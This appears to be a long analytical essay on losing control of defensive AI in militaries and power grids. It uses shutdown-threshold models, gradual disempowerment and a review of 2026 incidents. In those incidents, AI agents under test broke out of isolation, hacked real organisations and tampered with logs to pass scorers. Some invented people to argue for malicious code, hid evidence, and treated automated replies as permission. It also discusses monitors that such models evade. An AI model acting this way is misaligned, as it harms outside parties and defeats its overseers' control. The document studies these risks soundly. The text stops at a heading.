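Suppose H, the harm from leaving a harmful AI running, is 1,000. While the clerks can still take over, S, the loss from switching the AI off, might be 50, so the army should switch it off if q, the probability that it is acting harmfully, is above 5%. Once the army depends on the AI, S might be 400, which raises the threshold to 40%. An officer who sees a one-in-three chance that the AI is acting harmfully should then leave it running, because the expected harm of 333 is less than the loss of 400. When S was 50, the same officer would have switched it off and lost only 50.

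An operator also needs much more evidence to reach 40% than to reach 5%. Suppose the officer initially puts q at 1%. A warning sign would raise q to 5% if it were about five times as likely from a harmful system as from a healthy one, but it would have to be 66 times as likely to raise q to 40%. A truckload of ammunition sent to the wrong base might be enough for 5%, while reaching 40% might take falsified delivery records.

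S can be very large. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a blackout would have to affect around 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion of damage, or about $140 per person per day. At that rate, if five million people lost power for two days while staff took over from an AI, the damage would be about $1.4 billion. The true rate would vary with the length of the blackout and the season, but few officials would order the AI switched off on suspicion alone if they expected damage on this scale.

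Dependence raises the required q only if it increases S by a larger proportion than H. An AI that runs ten identical depots can do ten times the harm of an AI that runs one, but S may also be ten times as large, which would leave the threshold at 40%. Lost skills and low stocks are different because they raise S without making the AI's errors any less harmful. An army could therefore use AI widely and still be able to remove it if it kept its clerks in practice and its warehouses full.

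### Switching off during a crisis

In a crisis, S, the expected loss from switching off the AI, also includes the risk that a rival will attack while the system is off. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the rival would attack and do 1,000 units of damage. S would rise from 400 to 700, so q, the probability that the AI is acting harmfully, would have to be above 70% to justify switching it off. If the chance of attack were 60%, S would be 1,000, and the army would have no reason to switch off the AI even if it were certain that the AI was acting harmfully.

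A crisis also makes q harder to judge. In peacetime, an officer who sees ammunition going to the wrong base will suspect the AI. During a conflict, the enemy could have caused the same error by sending false orders, or the AI could be responding to a threat the officer doesn't know about. The warning sign is then weaker evidence against the AI, while the officer needs stronger evidence to act.

But war can also raise H, since misdirected ammunition does more harm when soldiers need it. If H doubled to 2,000 while S rose from 400 to 700, the threshold would fall from 40% to 35%. So rivalry doesn't always make a system harder to switch off, and is most likely to when the system's errors are tolerable and its absence would invite an attack.

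In 2003, during the Iraq war, the US military effectively took the Army's Patriot air defense system offline after it shot down a second friendly aircraft (CNAS, 2026). People were involved in both decisions to fire, but they didn't understand how the system worked, partly because of automation. The case suggests that a military can give up an automated defense during a war. However, the United States dominated the air over Iraq, so it could do without the Patriot fairly easily. A country facing hundreds of incoming missiles might have kept it running.

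CNAS considers the loss of trust after the shootdowns even more damaging than the shootdowns themselves. The loss of trust also matters for deterrence, because a defense that its owner is afraid to use won't stop an attack. RAND (2026) argues more generally that if damaging AI incidents keep happening, AI's value will depend on how much of its benefit remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A state that depends too heavily on a faulty supply system to switch it off keeps suffering that harm, so dependence can weaken it even if no rival attacks.

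A government can't easily reduce S once a crisis has begun. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, which simulated an AI crisis, prioritized having more resilient infrastructure, rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, and a detailed response plan in place beforehand. The depot's army would also need trained clerks and extra stocks in place before a crisis, because training a clerk takes months and its units have supplies for five days.

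### Who has authority during an incident

The shutdown condition assumes that someone can see what the system is doing and can stop it. In *How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 226 sources to ask whether people, AI systems or attackers determine the outcome when infrastructure is under stress. They concluded that the people formally in charge may not have effective control during an incident because of misalignment, decisions too fast for people to check, and automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI's output too much to intervene.

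In one scenario, a transmission company uses a vendor's AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and advise on operations. An attacker tampers with a document the assistant relies on, so the assistant recommends a switching action that looks reasonable but is unsafe. The operator, who has too many alerts and too little time, accepts the recommendation. Other tools then reuse the same bad information, which delays the recovery. The assistant never has standing authority, but its advice still determines what happens. Keeping AI in an advisory role, as most grid operators now do, therefore gives less protection than it seems to.

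Thapa and colleagues also find that organizations can leave it unclear who approves updates to a model, who deals with its vendor and who may order a return to the fallback. Suppose the night supervisor at a power company suspects the AI, but only the vendor can disable it, and the vendor won't act without approval from a manager who fears a blackout. The AI could keep running for an hour even if all three behaved responsibly. General calls for human oversight don't solve this problem. According to the review, they often leave out when staff should escalate a decision, or how to isolate a model and carry on without it.

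For this reason, Thapa and colleagues would judge a safeguard by the whole time from the start of an incident to effective containment, including the time people need to confirm the alarm, understand it, get a decision, carry it out and check that it worked. A delay also changes the shutdown condition. Suppose a faulty AI would do 1,000 of harm, spread evenly over 100 minutes. If it takes 45 minutes to reach someone with authority, switching off can prevent only 550 of that harm. With S at 400, q now has to be above 73% to justify switching off, compared with 40% at the start. Not knowing whom to call can therefore make a company less willing to switch off an AI.

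The review describes how authority can be lost but doesn't measure how often this happens. Only 40 of its sources dealt with control authority, and the researchers warn that these counts reflect published work, not the frequency of incidents. Even fewer sources, 23, covered how AI failures spread between infrastructure systems.

### Gradual disempowerment

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments could lose control of the AI they depend on. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if every AI system did what its operators wanted. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labor. For example, a state that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep their consent. That reason would weaken if AI did most of the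 work and taxes on AI profits funded the state.

Losses in one area could then cause losses in another. Companies that profited from replacing workers could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, making it easier to replace more workers. People might stay rich, perhaps through welfare payments or shares in AI companies, and so not notice how little they still decided. In the worst case, they could lose the ability to meet their basic needs.

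Clerks, drivers and dockworkers in military logistics can strike, resign or refuse to load weapons for a war they oppose. A government that automated their jobs would no longer need their cooperation. Even if the government could switch off the AI at any time, it might not want to, because it would then need those workers again.

Both accounts depend on competition, and neither requires an AI to plan a takeover. They differ on what prevents people from reversing the process. For Hendrycks and colleagues, an operator may want to remove a system but be unable to bear the consequences. For Kulveit and colleagues, the people who still have the power to reverse the process may have no reason to, while those harmed by it have lost their influence. A government that made its AI systems more reliable would reduce q in the shutdown condition, but it would not restore dockworkers' bargaining power.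 Kulveit and colleagues state that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

Their conclusion extends well beyond military logistics, since permanent disempowerment would require AI to replace people across most of the economy, culture and government, not just in a few ports and depots. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes evidence that a harmful mechanism exists from evidence that it could lead to a permanent catastrophe. Another critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The depot would become dependent without such progress, because its clerks would lose their skills even if the AI never improved after it was installed.

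*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that small reductions in human control might go unnoticed until people have already given up authority. It adds that researchers still need a clear formal definition of gradual disempowerment in military AI before they can look for it.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose measuring the change by counting decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree. Suppose three officers decide by majority which convoys leave first, so any two of them form a decisive coalition. If an AI replaces one officer, every majority still includes at least one human. Replacing a second officer with another AI removes only one more person, but the two systems can then outvote the remaining human.

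Moon and Boudreaux also warn that an AI can gain influence by choosing which options people see. If an AI shows three officers only three of 200 possible convoy plans, the officers have less control than a count of their votes would indicate. Counting votes also overstates human control when an officer approves whatever the AI recommends. The measures are therefore most useful when researchers have observed how people actually make decisions.

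They recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as military operations and critical infrastructure. They also want organizations to assess whether they have kept the expertise and institutions needed to restore human decision-making. The army in the example would regularly check what share of orders its clerks could fill without the AI. A fall from 100% to 60% would be a sign that S was rising, long before anyone suspected the AI of doing harm.

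### Old automation, slow adoption and competing suppliers

Infrastructure has relied on automation for decades without anyone losing control of it, which suggests that speed, standing authority and dependence aren't enough to cause loss of control. Protective relays, for example, disconnect a faulty power line in a fraction of a second without human approval, and no grid could run safely without them. But a relay follows a narrow rule, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than they can yet test a general-purpose AI, and its q is small and fairly well known. Kulveit and colleagues add that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex work, whereas AI could take over that work as well.

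Operators are also slow to adopt new technology. Thapa and colleagues describe old equipment, short testing windows, long approval processes and an aversion to risk, which give a utility time to find problems before it depends on an AI. However, an organization that takes ten years to install a system may also take years to remove it. Thapa and colleagues also report that infrastructure organizations are adopting generative AI and AI agents faster than they are developing ways to assure their safety. Some of this is "shadow AI", which staff use without approval, for instance to diagnose a fault. A utility might officially have no AI in its control room while its engineers already rely on it instead of the manuals.

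If suppliers compete, an army could replace a faulty AI with another company's product, which seems easier than going back to clerks. If the replacement could take over within a day, S might fall from 400 to 100, and the army would need a q of only 10% to switch. But the army would still depend on AI, because its clerks would still be out of practice.

The replacement helps only if a common-mode failure hasn't affected it too. Let c be the chance that the second system shares the fault if the first one has it. Switching suppliers then prevents only (1 − c) of the expected harm, and is worthwhile if

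q(1 − c)H > S

With H at 1,000 and S at 100, the required q is 10% if c is zero, 20% if c is 0.5 and 50% if c is 0.8. If both products run on the same faulty model, c could be close to 1, and changing suppliers would achieve almost nothing. An army should therefore find out whose model a second supplier uses before relying on that supplier.

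## Accidents and misaligned action in automated defenses

An army that can't safely switch off its AI has a problem only if the AI does something the army needs to stop. The argument's fourth premise is that this could happen, because AI systems with wide access and authority may act outside human intent. They could do so by accident, when a system works as designed but produces a result nobody wanted. They could also be misaligned and pursue aims their operators didn't set. Engineers can often find and correct the cause of an accident, but misalignment is harder to correct because a misaligned system may behave well during testing.

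### Systems that work as designed

The US Army's Patriot air defense system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and guides interceptors to the hostile ones. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. Ten days later, Patriot operators mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

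Scharre notes in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that people took part in both decisions to fire but didn't understand the system, partly because it was automated. A crew that believes a missile is about to hit its radar also has little time to question the classification, so approval can become a reflex. The same can happen to someone reviewing hundreds of cyber alerts.

The Patriot also had a huge number of chances to make a mistake. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board, which reviewed its performance, noted that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. A system that misclassifies a friendly aircraft once in a million observations would pass almost any test, but it would still make about five errors in five million observations. An AI that judged every connection on a national power grid could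 make that many observations in a day.

Automated systems can also cause an accident together even when none of them is faulty. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the main US share indexes fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. According to the joint report by the two US market regulators, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the firm's program sold faster. The futures market began to recover after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds.

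Scharre and other analysts fear a military equivalent, a "flash war", in which automated forces respond to one another and escalate faster than leaders can stop them. No such war has happened, but a simple model shows how one could. If state A's system answers each attack with one *a* times as large, and state B's answers with one *b* times as large, each full exchange multiplies the size of the attacks by *ab*. The fighting dies out if *ab* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

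With invented values of 1.5 for *a* and 0.8 for *b*, the attacks grow by 20% with each exchange. After 20 exchanges, which would take one minute at three seconds each, they are 38 times as large. If *b* were 0.6, they would shrink to about an eighth of their original size over the same 20 exchanges. B's system looks restrained in both cases because it always responds with a smaller attack than it received. B can't tell whether its system is safe by testing it at home, because its safety also depends on A's settings, which A keeps secret.

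A defense that only cuts links on its own network sends nothing back to the attacker, so it can't directly cause this kind of escalation. But a rival that sees vital systems suddenly disconnect could wrongly conclude that the country is preparing a first strike.

An accident becomes loss of control when it keeps doing harm and nobody can stop it without unacceptable losses, whatever the system's objectives are. The Patriot shootdowns don't qualify, because the US military could take the system offline and did. The flash crash doesn't qualify either, because the exchange could pause every trader at once. Two states at war have no authority above them that can pause both sides. If each could stop a flash war only by switching off its own defenses while the other's system kept attacking, both might keep fighting a war that neither had chosen.

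People can also lose control of a weapon without causing great harm. As Scharre notes, Stuxnet, a cyber weapon aimed at Iranian centrifuges, infected computers in 150 countries, but its designers had built in safeguards that prevented collateral damage. NotPetya had no such safeguards. The limits people set in advance can therefore matter more than their ability to step in later.

### Agents that went beyond their tests

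Until 2026, most evidence of AI systems acting against their operators' wishes came from artificial tests. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organizations without authorization.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the main model was a research system that the company never meant to release. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities and had tried to isolate them from the internet. From 8 July, the agents reached the internet anyway and shared discoveries on an improvised message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face in search of answers. They ran their own code on 41 parts of its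 production system and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three investigators from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 took part in the attack.

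The agents were trying to pass the test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours they had found a way to cheat on all its tasks. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs. Some had read a public description of the test, which said that the scorer also checked how an agent had found its answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so in many cases the agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days with nothing to gain.

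The agents also influenced one another. Some abandoned their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might help the group. One agent noted in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's system was unauthorized, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI uses this exchange to show how agents could manipulate each other into doing things nobody intended. According to the investigators' full report, at least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

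OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, a team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to the test, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, OpenAI shut down an internal service that the agents had taken over, and resumed testing two days later. It next noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the account of these missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI.

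Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three organizations during tests run by an outside partner. It later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. Anthropic's assessment covers seven runs. The instructions described a fictional target and told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

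Anthropic first called these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had often written that the systems around them were simulated, but it later withdrew that judgment. When researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from the middle of its incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier events were much more likely to recognize the systems as real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. An honest mistake about the setting would have been an accident, so this finding makes the incident look more like misalignment.

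AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July. Its *Incident Report* says AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. The targets were simulated, but the agents had live internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to argue for the change, and when someone challenged its earlier posts, it edited them to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm, three days after the behavior began.

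Anthropic says Claude never tried to hide evidence in the four incidents it assessed. That assessment leaves out AISI's runs, in which the same model did try to hide evidence. Both findings can be true, so it is unwise to generalize about a model from one set of incidents.

There is no evidence that any of these systems was trying to gain power for its own sake or avoid being shut down. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, and AISI attributes its agent's deception to persistence with a hard problem. But the operators wanted to learn what the models could do within the limits of a test, and the agents violated those limits to get a passing result, which is misalignment in the ordinary sense even without a secret plan. The agents that gathered access for the group departed even further from what OpenAI wanted.

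### How often models exceed their limits

Real incidents are a poor guide to how often such behavior occurs. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts but needed to examine only 9.2 million closely, because the rest showed no sign of internet access, without which a model has little chance to attack anyone.

Controlled tests give clearer rates of misaligned action. After its own incident, AISI built a simulation to see whether OpenAI's models would attempt a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results. Anthropic also re-created features of its incidents. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes figures from OpenAI's tests.

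| Test | Model | How often it went beyond its limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, live internet | Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 runs (21%) |
| AISI, live internet | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 runs (3%) |
| AISI, simulated supply-chain attack | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| AISI, simulated supply-chain attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| AISI, simulated supply-chain attack | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Anthropic, re-created incident | Claude Mythos 5 | About 80% |
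| Anthropic, re-created incident | Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | About 30% |
| OpenAI, authorized targets | GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% |
| OpenAI, authorized targets | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

AISI found GPT-6 Astra much more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to exceed its limits, while OpenAI found it much less likely. They can both be right, because their tests gave the models different opportunities to exceed those limits. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that in AISI's simulation, Astra proposed the attack after a summary of earlier failed attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish reliability across settings. A government therefore can't rely on a published figure for how often a model disobeys, and would have to test the model in conditions like those of its own network.

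The rate for Mythos 5 in AISI's live runs also needs careful interpretation, because the nine runs weren't independent decisions to break the rules. Later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In a defense with many agents on one network, a single bad decision could spread in the same way.

After AISI clarified the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply to use its best judgment. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

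A model may behave differently in a simulation if it suspects that the environment isn't real. In Anthropic's re-creation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their 30% rate may overstate how often they would take such actions in a real one. A model that suspects a test could also behave better than it would on a live system, which would make the measured rate too low.

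Even a perfect test score would leave some doubt. A model that exceeds its limits in 1% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of staying within them throughout 300 independent test runs. If that model then handled 1,000 serious incidents a year for a power company, it would exceed its limits in about ten of them.

At least one model failed its developer's own tests badly enough to delay a release. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope. We can't tell from the decision how often the model exceeded that scope. In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with stricter safeguards on risky cyber requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

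A third developer's models may have behaved similarly. On 20 October, about 40 agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization, for administrators' passwords and confidential test records. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, which retells a BleepingComputer report, a company called Trajectory Labs had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. Trajectory Labs said the agents were running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

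Public records are too incomplete to show whether the problem is growing. By 1 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). The security company Manifold counted 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that only 12% of the disclosures identified the exact model and version, and that companies took a median of 70 days to publish them. An increase in reports could mean that agents are misbehaving more, that more agents are in use, or that companies are more willing to disclose incidents.

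### What carries over to a defensive system

These were unusual conditions, and some of the differences should make a defensive AI safer. Most of the agents had orders to break into something, whereas a grid defender has orders to keep intruders out. Anthropic considers the behavior unlikely in ordinary use. It also says the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents, which wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated.

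But a military might remove the same safeguards on purpose. Filters that stop an AI from writing attack code can also obstruct a defender who needs such code to test a patch. Scharre notes in a CNAS essay that the Pentagon believes it must have access to models such as Claude without guardrails. Disabling safeguards makes the tests less representative of consumer chatbots, but possibly more representative of a defense ministry's AI.

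An AI defending a power grid would also start with access to the live network, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break out of an isolated environment before they could harm anyone. AISI's incident is a closer comparison, because the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and they misused it. OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told those agents how they could and couldn't use it. Grid operators would probably give clearer rules, but they couldn't foresee every use either.

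Impossible tasks seem especially dangerous. Of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules, although agents in other runs broke the rules even when they had a permitted way to succeed. An AI defending a power company could also face an impossible task if it has orders to remove every intruder and finds one operating from a vendor's computer that the company doesn't own. It should report that it can't finish the job, but the 2026 cases suggest that it might break into the vendor's computer instead.

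Armed forces rehearse on networks that closely resemble real ones, and a defensive AI might see thousands of simulated attacks for every real one. If it leans towards whatever conclusion lets it continue, as Mythos 5 did, it could decide that a real crisis is only a drill and take a drastic step on a live grid.

An enemy would try to bring about such mistakes. Scharre notes that an enemy could sabotage a military AI's training or leave false information where the system will find it. The 2026 cases suggest other methods. An AI that can mistake an automated reply for permission might also accept a forged one. If one agent can use a deadline to rush another, so could an enemy with access to their shared channel. This would fall somewhere between capture and misalignment, because the enemy wouldn't control the AI and would only need to give it an excuse for something it was already inclined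 to do.

No case in 2026 was a lasting escape from human control. People ended the incidents at OpenAI and AISI once they understood them, and little is lost by stopping an evaluation. On the scale that Stix and colleagues use, these incidents were probably deviations. Yet on 27 June OpenAI's staff let a test continue when they would have lost little more than some results by stopping it. An officer who had to leave a country's grid undefended to stop an AI would have a much stronger reason to wait.

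The models' growing ability makes such delays more dangerous. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken administrative control of a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168. AISI had ordered these attacks, so they don't show whether the models would disobey. But a defense system built on such a model might well be able to widen its own permissions if it tried. The network had no security team or automated incident response, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so the result doesn't show that they could do the same on a well-guarded grid.

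An unauthorized attack could also cross a border. In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. Australia is a close American ally and had good reason to believe that no one in Washington had ordered the break-in. China might be less sure if an American defensive AI got into one of its ministries' systems. The explanation could arrive late, too. OpenAI took until 20 July to connect its own agents to a break-in that Hugging Face had announced four days earlier.

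### AI as an insider threat

Scharre's main concern about the most capable systems is that they might secretly work against their users or developers to pursue their own goals. Researchers call this scheming. In tests, AI systems have lied, attempted blackmail, deliberately performed badly and tried to copy themselves to avoid deletion. Scharre calls scheming a new kind of insider threat for militaries. An insider threat comes from someone an organization trusts with access, such as an engineer who sells a power company's passwords.

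The comparison with insiders is useful because most security is designed to detect outsiders. A firewall won't stop an engineer who has permission to change it. Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, makes a similar point about companies, whose AI agents can improvise while using legitimate credentials. An AI that runs a power grid's defenses has information about which alarms exist and may be the system that monitors them.

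However, the agents of 2026 mostly resembled a reckless employee who breaks into a colleague's office to meet a deadline, rather than a spy. The OpenAI agents came closest to working against their operator when they tried to deceive the scorer and tamper with logs. Organizations have to guard against reckless insiders as well as disloyal ones, so the comparison with insiders holds even without a long-term plot, but the precautions differ. Telling a reckless system plainly that it lacks authorization may stop it, as often happened with Opus 4.7 when Anthropic re-ran parts of its incident with added clues. This wouldn't stop a scheming system, which would already know it lacked authorization and would wait until nobody was watching.

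Governments vet people before trusting them with secrets, and in some respects they can vet an AI more thoroughly. They can test one model with thousands of invented temptations, far more than an engineer would tolerate. But a model may recognize that it is being tested, and Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 later showed. Punishment is also a much weaker deterrent for an AI. An engineer tempted to sell passwords may fear prison, but nobody knows how to make a similar threat work reliably on an AI.

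Supervisors can also read much of an AI's reasoning, which they can't do with a person, but this advantage is fragile. Anthropic tested monitoring software that reads the reasoning for signs of sabotage and extreme recklessness. The software missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says Astra-class models could evade the company's monitors, though mostly in tests that instructed them to try.

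The most serious difference between a misaligned AI and a disloyal engineer is that the same AI can work in many places at once. The engineer is one person, and colleagues who don't share the motive may notice. A government that installs the same model at 50 power companies has in effect hired 50 copies of one employee, with the same flaws. The usual protection against insiders, requiring two people to approve a dangerous action, is much weaker when one copy checks another. Suppose an AI proposes a harmful action in 1% of cases. If a second, unrelated AI would wrongly approve 1% of those, one case in 10,000 gets through. If the second AI is a copy that shares the first one's error half the time, about one in 200 does.

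## When resilience against states raises the risk of losing control

Installing one AI model at 50 power companies protects them from a rival but exposes them all to the same flaws. Spare transformers would protect them less but wouldn't add that danger. So the argument's conclusion that resilience against states can create loss-of-control risk applies only to some measures, depending mainly on how much an AI can do without a person.

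### Three groups of measures

**Measures without AI**, such as separated networks, spare parts and manual fallbacks, reduce the expected loss from a rival by limiting how far an attack can spread and how long the damage lasts. They also reduce the expected loss from losing control of an AI. An escaped AI has fewer ways into a separated network, and operators who can run a grid by hand lose less by switching off an AI that misbehaves. But these measures do little to catch an intruder who is already moving through a connected network.

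**Advisory AI** makes forecasts, raises alarms and recommends actions, and people decide what to do. It should improve protection against a rival by helping staff find intruders sooner. It could either lower or raise the risk of losing control. The same alarms might reveal an escaped AI, but staff might also follow bad advice that they have no time to check.

**Standing authority** lets an AI isolate machines or redirect supplies by itself. It protects best against attacks that finish before a person can approve a response. It also raises the risk of losing control the most, because the AI already has the access it would need to do harm, and a country that relies on it may be unable to switch it off.

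Which group a system belongs to depends on how people use it. If staff reflexively approve everything an advisory AI recommends, it belongs in the group with standing authority. A separated network is no longer separate once an engineer connects an AI maintenance tool to it.

### Comparing the expected losses

The table compares the three groups using invented numbers in arbitrary units. Even a country with no defensive measures has an expected loss of 1 from loss of control, because companies and other governments use AI too.

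| Measures | Loss from a rival | Loss from loss of control | Total | Total if the rival threat doubles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 1 | 11 | 21 |
| Without AI | 7 | 0.6 | 7.6 | 14.6 |
| Advisory AI | 5 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Standing authority | 3.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 10 |

At the original threat level, advisory AI has the lowest total losses. Moving to standing authority would save 1.5 in losses from the rival but add 2 in losses from loss of control. If the rival threat doubled, the same move would save 3 and still add 2, making standing authority the best choice. An increase of just over a third would be enough to have this effect. If the threat fell below a fifth of its original level, measures without AI would be best.

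A government that overestimates the threat will therefore delegate too much. If the true loss from the rival is 10 but ministers believe it is 20, they will give the AI standing authority and triple the expected loss from losing control of it, for protection that isn't worth that risk. A government that underestimates the threat will keep people in charge of decisions it should have handed to an AI.

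In this example, underestimating the threat is the worse error. It leaves the country with a total of 11 instead of 10, while exaggerating the threat adds 0.5. This comparison alone gives no reason to lean towards restraint. A better reason is that a government can give an AI more authority later, but may find it hard to take it back once staff have lost their skills.

The choice depends on the ratio between the danger from a rival state and the danger of losing control of AI, so a government that overestimates both by a factor of two will still choose correctly. But a ministry with a large intelligence service and few people who test AI is unlikely to misjudge both by the same factor. As Mazarr warns, it may misjudge even the rival, despite its intelligence service.

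Reflex approval can also make advisory AI look better than it is. Suppose staff stop checking recommendations but take just as long to approve them. The country then has a loss of 5 from the rival, because advisory AI responds more slowly, and a loss of 3 from loss of control. The total of 8 is worse than the 7.6 it would have without any defensive AI.

### What the totals leave out

A government can use more than one group of measures. Suppose that measures without AI remove 30% of the loss from a rival and 40% of the loss from losing control, whatever else the government does. Adding them to advisory AI reduces the loss from the rival to 3.5 and the loss from losing control to 0.6, for a total of 4.1. This combination protects against the rival as well as standing authority does by itself, with a fifth of the loss-of-control risk.

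Adding the same measures to standing authority gives 2.45 and 1.8, for a total of 4.25. The two combinations are so close that a rival threat about 15% higher would make standing authority the better choice. An AI is less dangerous to a country that can manage without it, but for that reason good fallbacks may also encourage a government to delegate more.

Adding up the two losses also treats them as separate, but one can cause the other. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, players advised the US president after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first they didn't know who was responsible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act before China could move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread. They thought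 doing both would be very difficult. In the second half of the game, they learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled.

A country that guessed wrong could start a war because of an AI failure. Suppose this danger increases every loss from loss of control by half, from 1 to 1.5 for advisory AI and from 3 to 4.5 for standing authority. With the rival threat doubled, both options then total 11.5, so standing authority no longer has an advantage.

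The players also found responses that made sense whoever was behind the attack, including hardening infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised. Isolating those data centers would be harder for a country that ran its defensive AI in them, because doing so could switch off its defenses during an attack.

The biggest omission is uncertainty about the real numbers. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* says no one can know with certainty how AI will develop or change national security. In the original example, standing authority beats advisory AI only if its expected loss from loss of control is below 2.5. A government could not use any existing test to determine whether the true figure is 2 or 5.

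An average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. An expected loss of 3 could mean a 30% chance of losing 10 or a 0.1% chance of losing 3,000, and a country might never recover from a loss of 3,000. Measures without AI still look good across a very wide range of estimates because they reduce both kinds of loss. The main argument against them is their financial cost.

### Defenses that share a model

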